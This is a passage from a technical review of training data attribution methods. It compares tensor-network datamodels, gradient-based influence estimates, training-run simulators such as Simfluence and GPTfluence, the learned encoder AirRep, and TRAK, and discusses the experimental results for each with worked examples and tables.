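Penalising interactions among many groups is a reasonable default when nothing is known about how groups combine. But sometimes the output depends on many groups jointly in a simple way. In October 2026, Heidari and colleagues proposed tensor-network datamodels for such cases.

Suppose a model can answer a question only if it has learned four facts, each taught by a different group. If the output is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, then

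f = z₁z₂z₃z₄.

The interaction degree of a function is the largest number of groups multiplied together in any of its terms, so here it is 4. Surrogates of lower degree can only approximate f. If each group enters a subset with probability one half, the best linear datamodel explains 27% of the variance in f. Adding all pairs raises that to 67%, and adding all triples to 93%.

The formula itself is short, however, because it's a single product. Heidari and colleagues use surrogates that are sums of R products, each with one factor for every group:

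g(z) = Σᵣ (aᵣ₁ + bᵣ₁z₁)(aᵣ₂ + bᵣ₂z₂) … (aᵣ_d + bᵣ_dz_d).

A function's CP rank is the smallest R that reproduces it exactly. The term comes from the study of tensors, which are tables with any number of dimensions. The outcomes for all subsets of d groups fill a table with d dimensions and two positions along each, one for including the group and one for leaving it out. Fitting the surrogate means estimating the whole table from a few known entries, assuming that its rank is low.

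If a second question needs four other facts, the average accuracy on the two questions is ½z₁z₂z₃z₄ + ½z₅z₆z₇z₈, which has degree 4 and CP rank 2. A sum of two products over eight groups has 32 coefficients, compared with 163 for a polynomial that includes every interaction of up to four groups.

Heidari and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this example. Suppose there are m questions, and question a needs every group in a nonempty set Pₐ. Let f(S′) be the sum of positive weights cₐ over the questions for which S′ contains all of Pₐ. Then:

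- the interaction degree of f is the size of the largest Pₐ;
- the CP rank of f is at most m, and exactly m if no two of the sets share a group.

The bound on the rank holds because each question contributes one product. The result for the degree holds because all the weights are positive, so the longest products cannot cancel. Requiring more facts for each question raises the degree but not the bound on the rank.

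A low degree doesn't guarantee a low rank either. If each of 24 questions needs only one group, and no two need the same one, f is a linear datamodel with degree 1, but its CP rank is 24 by the same theorem. So a surrogate limited to a few products may be a poor choice when the effects of many groups are additive.

Redundant groups also produce interactions of high degree. Suppose a question needs two facts, and either of two groups can teach each one. Then

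f = (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄),

which has degree 4 and nine terms when multiplied out. For this case Heidari and colleagues use a second form of surrogate, the tensor train. It assigns two small matrices to each group, one for when the group is present and one for when it is absent, and multiplies the chosen matrices in a fixed order. The size of the matrices is the rank. When groups that teach the same fact are next to each other in the order, a rank of 2 is enough for any number of facts. The running product needs only two numbers, which record whether all earlier facts are covered and whether the current one is covered too. A tensor train can also represent any linear datamodel with a rank of 2.

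### A test with 24 groups

Heidari and colleagues designed their main experiment, the arithmetic chains on which the linear surrogate did badly, to have this structure. Each chain was three additions modulo 31, such as starting at 2 and adding 4, then 7, then 3. The training data taught each addition separately, so the test questions required the model to combine them. In each of the ten chains, two steps each had their own three interchangeable groups of training data, and background data that was always present taught the third step. The output was the average log-probability of the correct final answer. An ideal model of one chain has degree 6 and CP rank 4, and a tensor train of rank 2 can represent it.

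Each random subset included each group with probability one half. The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on each of 1,024 such subsets, and on each of another 256 to test the predictions. They did this with three seeds. The 1,024 subsets are about 0.006% of the 16.8 million possible ones. In the table, the prediction error is the squared error on new random subsets divided by the variance of the outcomes. The removal errors are typical errors in log-probability, for surrogates fitted to 1,024 subsets, after removing either all three groups that teach a step or just one group from the full training set.

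| Surrogate | Prediction error, 512 subsets | Prediction error, 1,024 subsets | All three groups removed | One group removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.687 | 0.669 | 2.741 | 1.184 |
| All pairs | 0.467 | 0.348 | 2.125 | 0.962 |
| All pairs and triples | 0.510 | 0.342 | 3.869 | 1.326 |
| Selected terms up to triples | 0.635 | 0.271 | 6.292 | 3.136 |
| RBF kernel | 0.386 | 0.257 | 2.100 | 1.011 |
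| Sum of products (CP) | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 | 0.780 |
| Tensor train | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 | 0.559 |

Doubling the number of subsets barely helped the linear surrogate, because most of its error came from interactions it cannot represent. Both tensor surrogates predicted new subsets better with 512 observations than any other surrogate did with 1,024.

The removal results are less impressive. A typical error of 1.395 in log-probability means the predicted probability of the right answer is off by a factor of about four, compared with about 15 for the linear surrogate. With only 256 subsets, the tensor train's error for removing all three groups was 2.614, slightly worse than the linear surrogate's 2.562, and the RBF kernel was the most accurate at 2.077. For removing one group, a surrogate that used only the number of groups in the subset had an error of 0.556, as good as the tensor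 train's. Removing one of three interchangeable sources has little effect, so a surrogate can be accurate in this case by predicting almost no change.

The polynomial surrogates again show that a surrogate can fit random subsets better but predict removals worse. Selecting terms up to triples gave a lower prediction error on random subsets than using all pairs (0.271 against 0.348), but almost three times the error for removing three groups. A likely reason is that removing three groups leaves a much larger training set than a typical random subset, and polynomials often predict poorly outside the range of their data. The removal leaves 21 groups, while a random subset contains about 12 on average and 21 or more only once in about 7,200 draws. The surrogates were fitted to many subsets missing all three groups, but almost certainly to none that also contained nearly all the others.

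The tensor train also had an advantage, because the researchers knew which groups taught which step and included an order based on that knowledge among the candidates for the fit. Someone working with ordinary training data would rarely have this knowledge. But the sum of products doesn't depend on the order of the groups, and its prediction error was nearly as low. A third tensor format, which arranges the groups in a tree, did worse than the linear surrogate, with an error of 0.766 at 1,024 subsets.

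In a related task with 12 groups, Heidari and colleagues tested whether surrogates could find sets of three groups that together provided everything required for a chain. They ranked all 220 sets by the strength of the predicted interaction and scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 when every useful set comes first. With 160 new subsets, the tensor train scored 0.762 and the surrogate with all pairs and triples scored 0.318. But when used to pick the best four groups to train on, the surrogate with all triples, the RBF kernel and the tensor train all found a complete set for every chain. A surrogate that ranks the best subsets highly may be enough for choosing good data, even if it gets the rest of the function wrong.

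### Smaller gains in ordinary fine-tuning

Heidari and colleagues also tested data that they had not designed to have a low rank. In one experiment they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model, on documents that linked people to sports and types of music. The experiment had ten removable groups and 88 distinct subsets. The linear surrogate left 42% of the variance in new subsets unexplained, compared with 33% for a single sum of products and 27% for an average of several. This improvement was much smaller than the drop from 67% to 7% in the arithmetic task. A surrogate with terms for all pairs did no better than the linear one.

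The results for AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, were more mixed. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on all 256 subsets of eight groups of training data, for six sizes of LoRA adapter and three seeds. They could then compute each group's exact Shapley value, which is the average effect of adding that group when the groups are added in a random order. The tensor train estimated these values from half of the subsets with a median error of 32.9%, compared with 35.6% for the linear surrogate. KernelSHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values directly, had an error of 12.3%. When the researchers combined results over different numbers of observed subsets, polynomial and RBF surrogates outperformed tensor surrogates at all six adapter sizes.

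The tensor train's advantage over the linear surrogate also depends on how many outcomes are available. For a simple classifier of human activities from sensor data, with ten groups and 1,024 possible subsets, the tensor train's prediction error was 0.743 with 128 subsets, close to the linear surrogate's 0.761. With 512 subsets, the errors fell to 0.151 and 0.405, respectively. But 512 is half of all possible subsets, and observing the outcomes for half would be infeasible with 24 groups.

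Heidari and colleagues tested more than a few dozen parts only in their experiments on prompts, where each prompt contained four of 500 candidate examples. On coin-flip questions, the tensor and RBF surrogates had nearly the same error, about 10% below the linear surrogate's. On school mathematics problems, the RBF surrogate was the most accurate when the surrogates were fitted to 800 prompts.

Interactions can also change during training. In another arithmetic experiment, Heidari and colleagues trained models on every subset of eight groups and tested them every two epochs (passes through the data). For problems with five operations, interactions accounted for up to about 66% of the variance between subsets during training, but only about 22% at the end. Two halves of the most relevant data reinforced each other while the model was learning the task and became redundant afterwards. A surrogate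 fitted to partly trained models could therefore predict the wrong kind of interaction for fully trained models.

Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of their surrogate depend on the structure of the task, the choice of rank and the success of the numerical fit. The tensor train also needs a suitable order of groups. The surrogate makes better use of each training run, but retraining still takes a lot of compute, and the method doesn't replace the runs with simulations as Zhang, Duan and Zhang do.

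### Computing interactions from gradients

The number of possible interactions is a problem only for methods that estimate each one from outcomes. Heo and colleagues (May 2026) instead compute interactions from the gradients of one trained model, which makes interactions between single examples practical to compute.

They begin with the usual influence-function estimate of how removing example i would shift the model's parameters. Let uᵢ be this shift multiplied by n, the number of training examples, and let u be the sum of uᵢ over the removed group R. If G is the gradient of the target loss with respect to the parameters and H is its curvature matrix, the estimated rise in loss after the removal is

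(1/n) G · u + (1/(2n²)) u · Hu.

The first term is the sum of the effects of removing each example alone. The second contains a contribution uᵢ · Huⱼ for every pair of examples in the group. This contribution is usually positive when the two removals would shift the parameters in similar directions. The formula uses only the summed shift u, so we don't need to compute the pairs one by one.

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) had earlier corrected the estimate of how the parameters shift, while keeping the shift's effect on the output linear. This improved predictions for linear models, but for deep networks neither the original nor the corrected estimates correlated significantly with retraining results. When Heo and colleagues added this correction to their own, the correlation either barely changed or dropped substantially. They argue that the loss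 changes smoothly with the parameters, but that a retrained network's parameters may not change smoothly with the weights on the data.

The formula assumes that the parameter shifts of single examples add up, so it captures only the interactions that come from the curvature of the output. For a linear classifier, the margin between two classes is linear in the parameters, so H is zero and the estimate reduces to a plain sum. But two copies of a training example can be redundant for that classifier, because the second copy may hardly change what it learns. The correction is therefore most useful when the output is a loss, and it can miss redundancy in the margin that a surrogate fitted to retrained models could detect.

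## Surrogates that learn from training runs and from the text of examples

A datamodel takes only the inclusion vector as input, so it cannot account for the order or repetition of examples, or make predictions about examples outside its training set. A surrogate that predicts the loss at every step of a training run can account for order and repetition, and one that takes the text of the examples as input can make predictions about new examples.

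### Simulating a training run

Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, built a simulator of the training run itself. Its inputs are the target's loss before training and a curriculum, which lists the examples in each batch in order. Its output is a predicted loss on the target after every step. If Lₜ is the loss after step t, the simulator assumes that

Lₜ = aₜLₜ₋₁ + bₜ.

Here aₜ is the sum of Aᵢ over the examples in the batch, and bₜ is the sum of Bᵢ over the same examples. Each training example therefore has a multiplicative effect, which scales the loss, and an additive effect, which changes it by a fixed amount.

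Suppose each batch has one example and the loss starts at 4.0. Examples 1 and 2 teach the same fact, and both have A = 0.5 and B = 0. Example 3 is about something else and has A = 0.9 and B = 0.2. We can simulate the run by hand, then repeat it with examples removed.

| Step | All three examples | Without example 2 | Without examples 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Example 1 | 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0 | 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.0 | none |
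| Example 2 | 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 | none | none |
| Example 3 | 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.1 | 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.0 | 0.9 × 4.0 + 0.2 = 3.8 |

Removing either example 1 or example 2 raises the final loss by 0.9, but removing both raises it by 2.7, which is more than the sum of 1.8. The multiplicative effect captures this redundancy because whichever example comes second halves a loss that the other has already halved. Order also matters, since the final loss would be 0.95 instead of 1.1 if example 3 came first.

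The simulator can represent exact copies. An example with A = 0 and B = 1.0 sets the loss to 1.0 whatever it was before, so a second copy changes nothing. But it also erases the effects of all earlier examples, including unrelated ones, and any A below 1 shrinks those effects. With only two numbers per example, the simulator cannot represent one pair as redundant and another as not.

For batches of one example in a fixed order, this model is a special case of the rank-2 tensor train that Heidari and colleagues later used. Simfluence gets an observation from every training step at which the loss was recorded, whereas a datamodel gets only one from the whole run. Because the previous loss Lₜ₋₁ is also recorded, ordinary linear regression can fit the A's and B's. Guu and colleagues added a penalty on the squares of the A's and B's, and fitted a separate simulator for each target.

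With n training examples there are 2n unknowns, so without the penalty the regression needs at least 2n recorded steps to determine them. Simulating a removal can also go wrong when batches contain several examples. In a batch of four, an example with no effect has A = 0.25, because the four values of A must sum to 1. If we drop it without replacing it, the simulator wrongly predicts that the loss will fall by a quarter.

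The simulator cannot model some interactions between training examples. In an example from Guu and colleagues, one training example teaches that Paris is in France, and a later one teaches that France is in Europe. Together they may be enough for a model to learn that Paris is in Europe, though neither is enough alone. The simulator's only record of past training is the current loss on the target, so if the first example leaves that loss unchanged, the simulator predicts the same effect for the second example whether or not the model was trained on the first.

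### Accuracy on new runs

Guu and colleagues tested the simulator on fine-tuning, in which a trained language model learns from a smaller, specialised dataset. They used two models, T0 with 3 billion parameters and a version of T5. The tasks were RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), COPA (choosing the more plausible continuation) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

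Each combination of task, model and fine-tuning method had 32 training runs. Twenty were used to fit the simulators, two to choose the size of the penalty, and ten for testing. On RTE and COPA, each run used 64 examples from a pool of 100 and went through them four times in batches of four. The 20 fitting runs therefore provided 1,280 steps for estimating 200 unknowns, whereas a linear datamodel would have had 20 observations for its 100 weights.

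The table shows results for T0 when fine-tuning changed only a small set of parameters. The error is the squared error in the loss, averaged over all steps and targets. The rank correlation compares the targets' predicted and actual losses at the end of a run.

| Method | COPA error | COPA rank correlation | RTE error | RTE rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, all steps | 5.79 | 0.47 | 3.73 | 0.03 |
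| Additive effects only | 2.51 | 0.79 | 3.10 | 0.54 |
| Multiplicative effects only | 1.56 | 0.76 | 5.82 | 0.60 |
| Both | 1.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

TracIn did worst in every column except the RTE error, where the simulator with only multiplicative effects was worse. TracIn did this poorly even though Guu and colleagues gave it an unfair advantage by rescaling its predictions to fit the true losses. The additive simulator has the same form as TracIn but uses measured changes in loss instead of estimates from gradients, so much of the improvement over TracIn came from measuring those changes in real runs. The rest came from adding multiplicative effects.

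Accuracy was lower when fine-tuning changed all the parameters. The full simulator's rank correlations for T0 were 0.63 on COPA and 0.81 on RTE. For T5 they were 0.57 on COPA, 0.40 on RTE, and 0.38 on Winogrande, where the pool had 1,536 examples.

These correlations are less relevant to removals than they appear. They measure how well the simulator ranks different targets within one run, while the LDS measures how well a surrogate ranks different training subsets for one target. Some targets are hard whatever the training data, and the simulator starts from each target's true initial loss, so it could rank the targets well without predicting how the choice of subset affects any of them. The step-by-step errors are better evidence, but they also don't separate the effects of particular examples from the general course of training.

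The held-out runs used new random subsets, in new random orders, of examples already used to fit the simulator. Guu and colleagues also wanted to predict the effects of changes such as removing a whole group or repeating an example ten times. Their test runs had the same length and number of repetitions as the runs used for fitting, so they had to assume those predictions would be accurate. The simulator could not predict the effect of new training examples, and each new target needed its own simulator.

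### Adding the content of examples

Guu and colleagues suggested replacing the fixed numbers for each example with numbers computed from its content. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Training Data Influence of GPT Models* with a simulator called GPTfluence. A network called a sentence encoder turns the text of each training example and each target into a list of numbers (an embedding). Learned matrices transform the two embeddings, and the inner product of the transformed embeddings gives A for that pair. Another set of matrices gives B. The encoder stays fixed, and one simulator is used for all targets.

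GPTfluence can also base its prediction on several earlier losses instead of only the last one, and can predict scores for generated text as well as the loss. Chai and colleagues collected over 350 training runs of Pythia language models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on five tasks. When they fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of tasks, GPTfluence's average squared error was 0.066, compared with 0.933 for Simfluence. When they fine-tuned a smaller model on one task at a time, the errors were much closer, at 0.015 for GPTfluence and 0.026 for Simfluence, and the rank correlations were almost identical.

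In the translation results, a high rank correlation is weak evidence that a method predicts well. For the model with 410 million parameters, even a crude method that uses only the final model's gradients scored 0.96. All the methods start from the true initial losses, and the order of the targets probably changed little during training.

GPTfluence's main attraction is that it can make predictions for examples it has never seen. Chai and colleagues tested this on RTE and on WebNLG, a task of turning structured facts into sentences. Here are the results for fine-tuning on a single task.

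| What was new to the simulator | RTE error | RTE rank correlation | WebNLG error | WebNLG rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the choice and order of examples | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.011 | 0.99 |
| Training examples | 0.346 | 0.91 | 1.251 | 0.89 |
| Targets | 0.351 | −0.02 | 0.403 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.984 | −0.05 | 0.886 | 0.19 |

With new targets, the rank correlation fell almost to zero. With new training examples, it stayed high, but the squared error rose about tenfold on RTE and more than a hundredfold on WebNLG, where the typical error in the loss went from about 0.1 to 1.1. In this second case, the simulator had already learned how the targets behave, so it could rank them without correctly predicting the effects of the new training data.

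When the researchers fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks, the rank correlation for new training examples was only −0.08 on RTE and 0.36 on WebNLG. These results don't support the abstract's description of "robust generalization" to unseen training data. A likely reason is that the training runs had too little variety for a simulator to learn how an example's text relates to its effect. The runs for each single-task simulator used only 200 different training examples.

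### Training an encoder on the outcomes of 10,000 small models

*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses far more data to make a simpler prediction. Its surrogate, AirRep, ignores the order of training and predicts only how well a model will do on a target after training on a group of examples. Like GPTfluence, AirRep uses a text encoder, but Sun and colleagues trained the encoder itself for this purpose. They started from GTE-Small, which has 30 million parameters and had already been trained to match texts with similar meanings.

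They generated the training data as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 target examples and a separate pool of 100,000 training examples from a large dataset.
2. Draw 100 random subsets of 1,000 examples from the pool.
3. Fine-tune Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, on each subset, and record its loss on every target.
4. Repeat the whole procedure 100 times with new draws.

This took 10,000 fine-tuned models and produced 100 million losses. For each target, Sun and colleagues took each model's loss, subtracted the average over the 100 models in the same round, divided by the variance, and reversed the sign. The result r is high for subsets that lowered the loss on the target more than most. It doesn't depend on whether the target is easy or hard, so AirRep cannot do well just by learning which targets have low losses.

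AirRep then learns from pairs of subsets. If r is higher for subset i than for subset j, its score f should be higher too. The training loss for one target is

−Σ wᵢⱼ log σ(fᵢ − fⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs with rᵢ > rⱼ, and σ is the logistic function, which converts the difference in scores to a number between 0 and 1. The weight wᵢⱼ is the difference between rᵢ and rⱼ, up to a maximum of 5. Differences below 0.1 get a weight of zero, because training noise could easily have put those subsets in the wrong order. For example, suppose the true difference is 2. The pair adds 0.63 to the loss if AirRep scores the better subset 1 point higher, and 2.63 if it scores it 1 point lower.

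AirRep learns only to rank subsets, so its scores are not in units of loss. To predict how much a removal would change the loss, someone would have to retrain on a few subsets and fit a conversion from scores to losses.

The subsets are also small, with 1,000 examples drawn from a pool of 100,000 (a sampling fraction of 0.01). As with datamodels fitted at a small sampling fraction, the recorded losses therefore mostly measure the effect of adding an example when its duplicates are absent, rather than the effect of removing it from the full pool.

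### Combining the examples in a group

To score a group, AirRep first computes how well each training example matches the target. The match sᵢ is the inner product of the two embeddings. The group's score is a weighted average of the matches,

f = Σ pᵢsᵢ, with pᵢ = exp(|sᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(|sⱼ|).

This is a form of attention, an operation that gives more weight to the more relevant items in a list. Strong matches, positive or negative, dominate the average, so a few relevant examples can stand out among hundreds of irrelevant ones.

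A group of four examples with matches of 3, 3, 1 and 0 has a score of 2.81. Removing one of the two best matches lowers the score only to 2.65, but removing both lowers it to 0.73. The score is therefore not additive, and the two best examples are largely redundant under it.

It does so even if the examples contain different information, because the weights depend on how each example matches the target and not on how the training examples resemble each other. AirRep cannot represent that two facts are useful only together. Including every example in a group twice also leaves the score unchanged, because each copy gets half the weight.

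Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Pretraining with Group-Level Data Influence Modeling*, used a text encoder that does compare training examples with each other. They trained it on the measured change in a model's loss after training on one example and then another. At its initial settings, the encoder's prediction for a pair is

I₁ + (1 − s)I₂,

where I₁ and I₂ are the predicted effects of each example alone and s is the similarity of their embeddings. If the two are nearly identical, the second adds almost nothing. If they are very different, the formula can increase its effect. Two further numbers, which training adjusts, control how strongly similarity counts.

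Yu and colleagues used these predictions to choose data for training language models from scratch. Their model with 412 million parameters had an average score of 0.235 on 22 tasks, compared with 0.223 for an earlier method that scored each example separately and 0.214 for random selection. With 1.4 billion parameters, the scores were 0.307, 0.303 and 0.295, so the advantage over separate scoring was much smaller. Choosing the data took 12% of the total computation for the smaller model and 7% for the larger. The method predicts the immediate effect of adding data to a partly trained model, averaged over a set of reference tasks. It has not been tested on predicting the effect of removing data and retraining.

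### How well AirRep ranks training subsets

Sun and colleagues measured AirRep's LDS on four datasets, with 100 random subsets for each. FLAN is a collection of standard language tasks written as instructions, Alpaca and Tulu contain instructions with responses, and SafeRLHF contains safe and unsafe answers to questions. LESS and LoGRA are both gradient-based methods. The second column shows how many numbers each method stores per training example.

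| Method | Numbers stored | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE-Small, without further training | 384 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| LESS | 8,196 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| LoGRA, small | 1,152 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| LoGRA, large | 18,432 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| AirRep | 384 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

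AirRep scored highest on every dataset, but its lead over the larger version of LoGRA was tiny on FLAN and Tulu. Almost all of its advantage came from Alpaca and SafeRLHF. Each gradient method also used only one trained model. Averaging over several models would probably have improved the gradient methods' results, as Vary and colleagues found for other gradient-based scores, though it would also have made the methods slower.

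Ordinary text similarity was almost useless on three of the four datasets. Training the encoder but taking a plain average of the matches raised the average LDS from 0.08 to 0.20, and adding attention raised it to 0.26. About two-thirds of the improvement did not require modeling interactions between training examples. Adding attention to GTE-Small or LoGRA without training the encoder for it made little difference.

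AirRep processes new training examples about 80 times faster than the larger LoGRA and stores about a fiftieth as much data, but it has to be trained first. Fine-tuning the 10,000 small models took about 20 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and training the encoder took another five, for a total of about 200 GPU-hours. That is a seventh of the time it took to train Ilyas and colleagues' networks at a sampling fraction of one half, and the encoder can be reused with other training sets.

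Sun and colleagues also calculated how many examples AirRep must process before its speed makes up for its set-up time. They used a version of AirRep trained on just enough data to match the smaller LoGRA. Including set-up, both methods needed 5.6 GPU-hours to process about 475,000 examples, and AirRep was faster beyond that. With 24 GPU-hours, it could process over 100 million examples, compared with about 2 million for LoGRA. The full version of AirRep must process many more examples before it saves time, since LoGRA could process about 17 million in 200 GPU-hours at its speed in this comparison.

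### Which kinds of new data AirRep can handle

None of the data in the LDS tests had appeared in AirRep's own training. For FLAN, Sun and colleagues used a version of AirRep trained on other FLAN examples, so the results show that it can make predictions for new training examples and new targets from a familiar collection. For SafeRLHF, they used a version trained on UltraChat, a large set of conversations, so both the examples and the kind of data were new. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of generalisation than GPTfluence provided, especially for new targets.

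AirRep's results were more mixed when Sun and colleagues tested whether the training example it ranked highest for a target had the same label as the target, such as the same task or safety category. On FLAN, the labels matched for 86% of targets, compared with 51% for GTE-Small. On SafeRLHF, AirRep matched 87%, below GTE-Small's 91%. Sun and colleagues suggest that AirRep couldn't learn about harmful content because its training data, UltraChat, doesn't contain any. Training an encoder on measured outcomes can thus make it worse at recognizing distinctions that are absent from its training data.

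AirRep also worked for models other than the one that generated its training data. For Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, it ranked FLAN subsets about as well as the best gradient methods. It outperformed LoGRA on a LLaMA model with 1 billion parameters, and its lead was larger on subsets with more examples than the 1,000-example subsets it had trained on.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues used AirRep to choose the 1,000 best training examples for each of 66 tasks. Models trained on these sets did about as well as models trained on sets chosen by gradient methods or on all the data. This tested adding chosen examples, using scores for single examples instead of the pooled score for a group. No experiment removed a chosen group from a large training set and compared the retrained model with AirRep's prediction. All the experiments involved fine-tuning, so AirRep's usefulness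 for data from a model's original training was untested.

### Successors in 2026

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation needed to produce training data for such encoders. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) replaced the thousands of fine-tuned models with gradients from one model. They measured how similar the gradients of training and target examples were, then trained a small encoder to reproduce the resulting rankings from the text alone. For a target model with 4 billion parameters, the encoder was 35 times faster than LoGRA. Compared with LoGRA running on a smaller model, it made up for its set-up after about 25,000 examples.

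The encoder can be only as accurate as the gradient scores it imitates, and Kachler and colleagues measured its ranking accuracy against those scores instead of retrained models. They also tested it on two practical tasks. It scored 0.65 out of a perfect 1 at finding toxic examples hidden among ordinary conversations, compared with 0.66 for LESS and 0.54 for the same encoder without the extra training. In the second task, tracing facts to the training examples that state them, its top 50 results included 46% of the relevant examples, compared with 50% for LESS.

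Kachler and colleagues report that Influcoder's performance "drops significantly" on kinds of data absent from its training, and they recommend gradient methods when the data could come from any source. They did not test AirRep, which was trained on a different signal and far more varied examples. Still, their result is a reason to check a text-based surrogate against a few retrained models before using it on a new kind of data.

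*Prototype Language Models* (July 2026) describes a language model whose predictions pass through a sparse set of readable components. It suggests that future versions could train these components to match measured subset effects like those used for AirRep, which would connect the surrogate more closely to the model. Another approach uses neither gradients nor training runs. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a language model a fine-tuning dataset and asks it to list the behaviour changes the data would cause. This forecast can cover behaviours that nobody thought to measure, but it only describes changes and doesn't predict the output on a target.

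*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared the scores of 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings and shared words generally agreed little with each other. Agreement depended heavily on the task but was similar across models. If the relationship between an example's text and its gradient also changes more between tasks than between models, an encoder trained to predict gradient scores should transfer more easily to a new model than to a new task. It is unknown whether the same is true of an encoder trained on the outcomes of real training runs, like AirRep, because the study did not retrain any models.

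## Predicting removals from gradients instead of retrained models

A linear datamodel gets its weights from a regression on the outputs of many retrained networks. Influence functions can supply one weight per training example from a single trained model. If a weight multiplies each example's loss during training, it is 1 in ordinary training and 0 after a removal, and Iᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to example i's weight at 1. Extending that slope in a straight line from 1 down to 0 gives a prediction for removing any set R:

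f(S) − f(S without R) ≈ Σ Iᵢ, summed over the examples in R.

This has the same form as a linear datamodel's prediction. Park and colleagues note that using a first-order approximation in the example weights is the same as assuming that the examples' effects add, so interactions between examples cause the same problems here.

The simplest possible model is the average of its training data. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average is 4. The influence of the 10, which is the gradient-based estimate of how much removing it lowers the average, is (10 − 4)/4 = 1.5, but the actual drop is 2. The estimate is too small because the 10 has pulled the average towards itself. That pull, called the example's leverage, is 1/4 here, and dividing the estimate by 1 − 1/4 gives exactly 2. The effect of removing a group is harder to predict. Removing both 3 and 10 lowers the average by 2.5, but their exact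 individual effects add up to only 1.67.

For models with a single best fit, such as logistic regression, statisticians have a formula for the slope:

Iᵢ = −∇f · H⁻¹∇Lᵢ.

Here ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss, H is the curvature matrix of the total training loss, and ∇f is the gradient of the output on the target. Extra weight on example i moves the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss, H⁻¹ determines how far they move before the other examples' gradients balance the extra weight, and ∇f converts the movement into a change in output. The formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss. Neural network training rarely does, and H is far too large to compute for most networks. Park and colleagues tested an older influence-function method on CIFAR-10 in 2023 and measured an LDS of 0.04.

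### TRAK: treating the network as a logistic regression

Park and colleagues' own method, TRAK, replaces the network with a simpler model for which a good formula exists:

1. Approximate the network's output as a straight-line function of its parameters, starting from their final values. The network then acts like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. The output is the log-odds of the correct label, which makes this work for any number of classes.
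2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shorten it from millions of numbers to k numbers, usually a few thousand.
3. Apply an approximate leave-one-out formula for logistic regression to the shortened gradients.
4. Repeat this for several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount, and set any score smaller than that amount to exactly zero.

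If φ is the target's shortened gradient, φᵢ is that of training example i, and the rows of the matrix Φ are the shortened gradients of all the training examples, then the score from one network is

φ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ × (1 − pᵢ).

The last factor is the probability that the network gives to wrong labels for example i, so examples that the network has learned perfectly get almost no credit. The middle matrix plays the role of H⁻¹ and discounts directions that many training examples share. In a test on two classes of CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.50 with both parts, 0.39 without the last factor and 0.06 without the matrix. The full formula also corrects for leverage, but Park and colleagues left that out because it made no difference to the score.

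Training the networks on random subsets helps with redundant examples. When an example has a duplicate, the full dataset contains both copies, but many random halves contain only one. The average of the networks' scores is therefore closer to a datamodel weight than to a leave-one-out effect.

In 2023, TRAK was much cheaper than regression for a similar LDS. The times are for one A100 GPU.

| Dataset | TRAK: models | Minutes | LDS | Datamodels: models | Minutes | LDS |
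|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 20 | 0.27 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.20 |
| QNLI | 10 | 640 | 0.42 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 2,920 | 0.19 | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.14 |

These datamodels used far fewer networks than the best datamodels, which used hundreds of thousands, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that datamodels can outperform TRAK with enough computation. The highest score they reported for TRAK on CIFAR-10 was 0.41, using 100 networks. Training noise would limit even a perfect predictor to roughly 0.75 in a test like this, so TRAK reached a little over half of the maximum possible score.

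TRAK scores from 100 networks were about as good as datamodels from 50,000 at finding small sets of CIFAR-10 images whose removal changes a prediction. Park and colleagues also fine-tuned mT5, a small language model, on about 1.56 million short texts and picked 50 facts that it had learned from them. They then removed some of the texts and fine-tuned again. Removing the roughly 18,000 texts that TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for a similar number chosen by word matching and 12% for every text labelled as stating one of the facts. The model could apparently work out many of the facts from other texts, and someone deleting data by subject would easily miss those texts.

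### Which of TRAK's approximations does harm

Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, calculated how much error each of the first three steps adds to the effect of removing one example. They compared two extreme cases, one where the target is identical to the training example and one where it is unrelated to all the training data. If n is the number of training examples and b is the length of the true parameter vector, the effect is proportional to b²/n in the first case and b/n in the second. In a large model b is large, so removing a related example has a much larger effect than removing an unrelated one.

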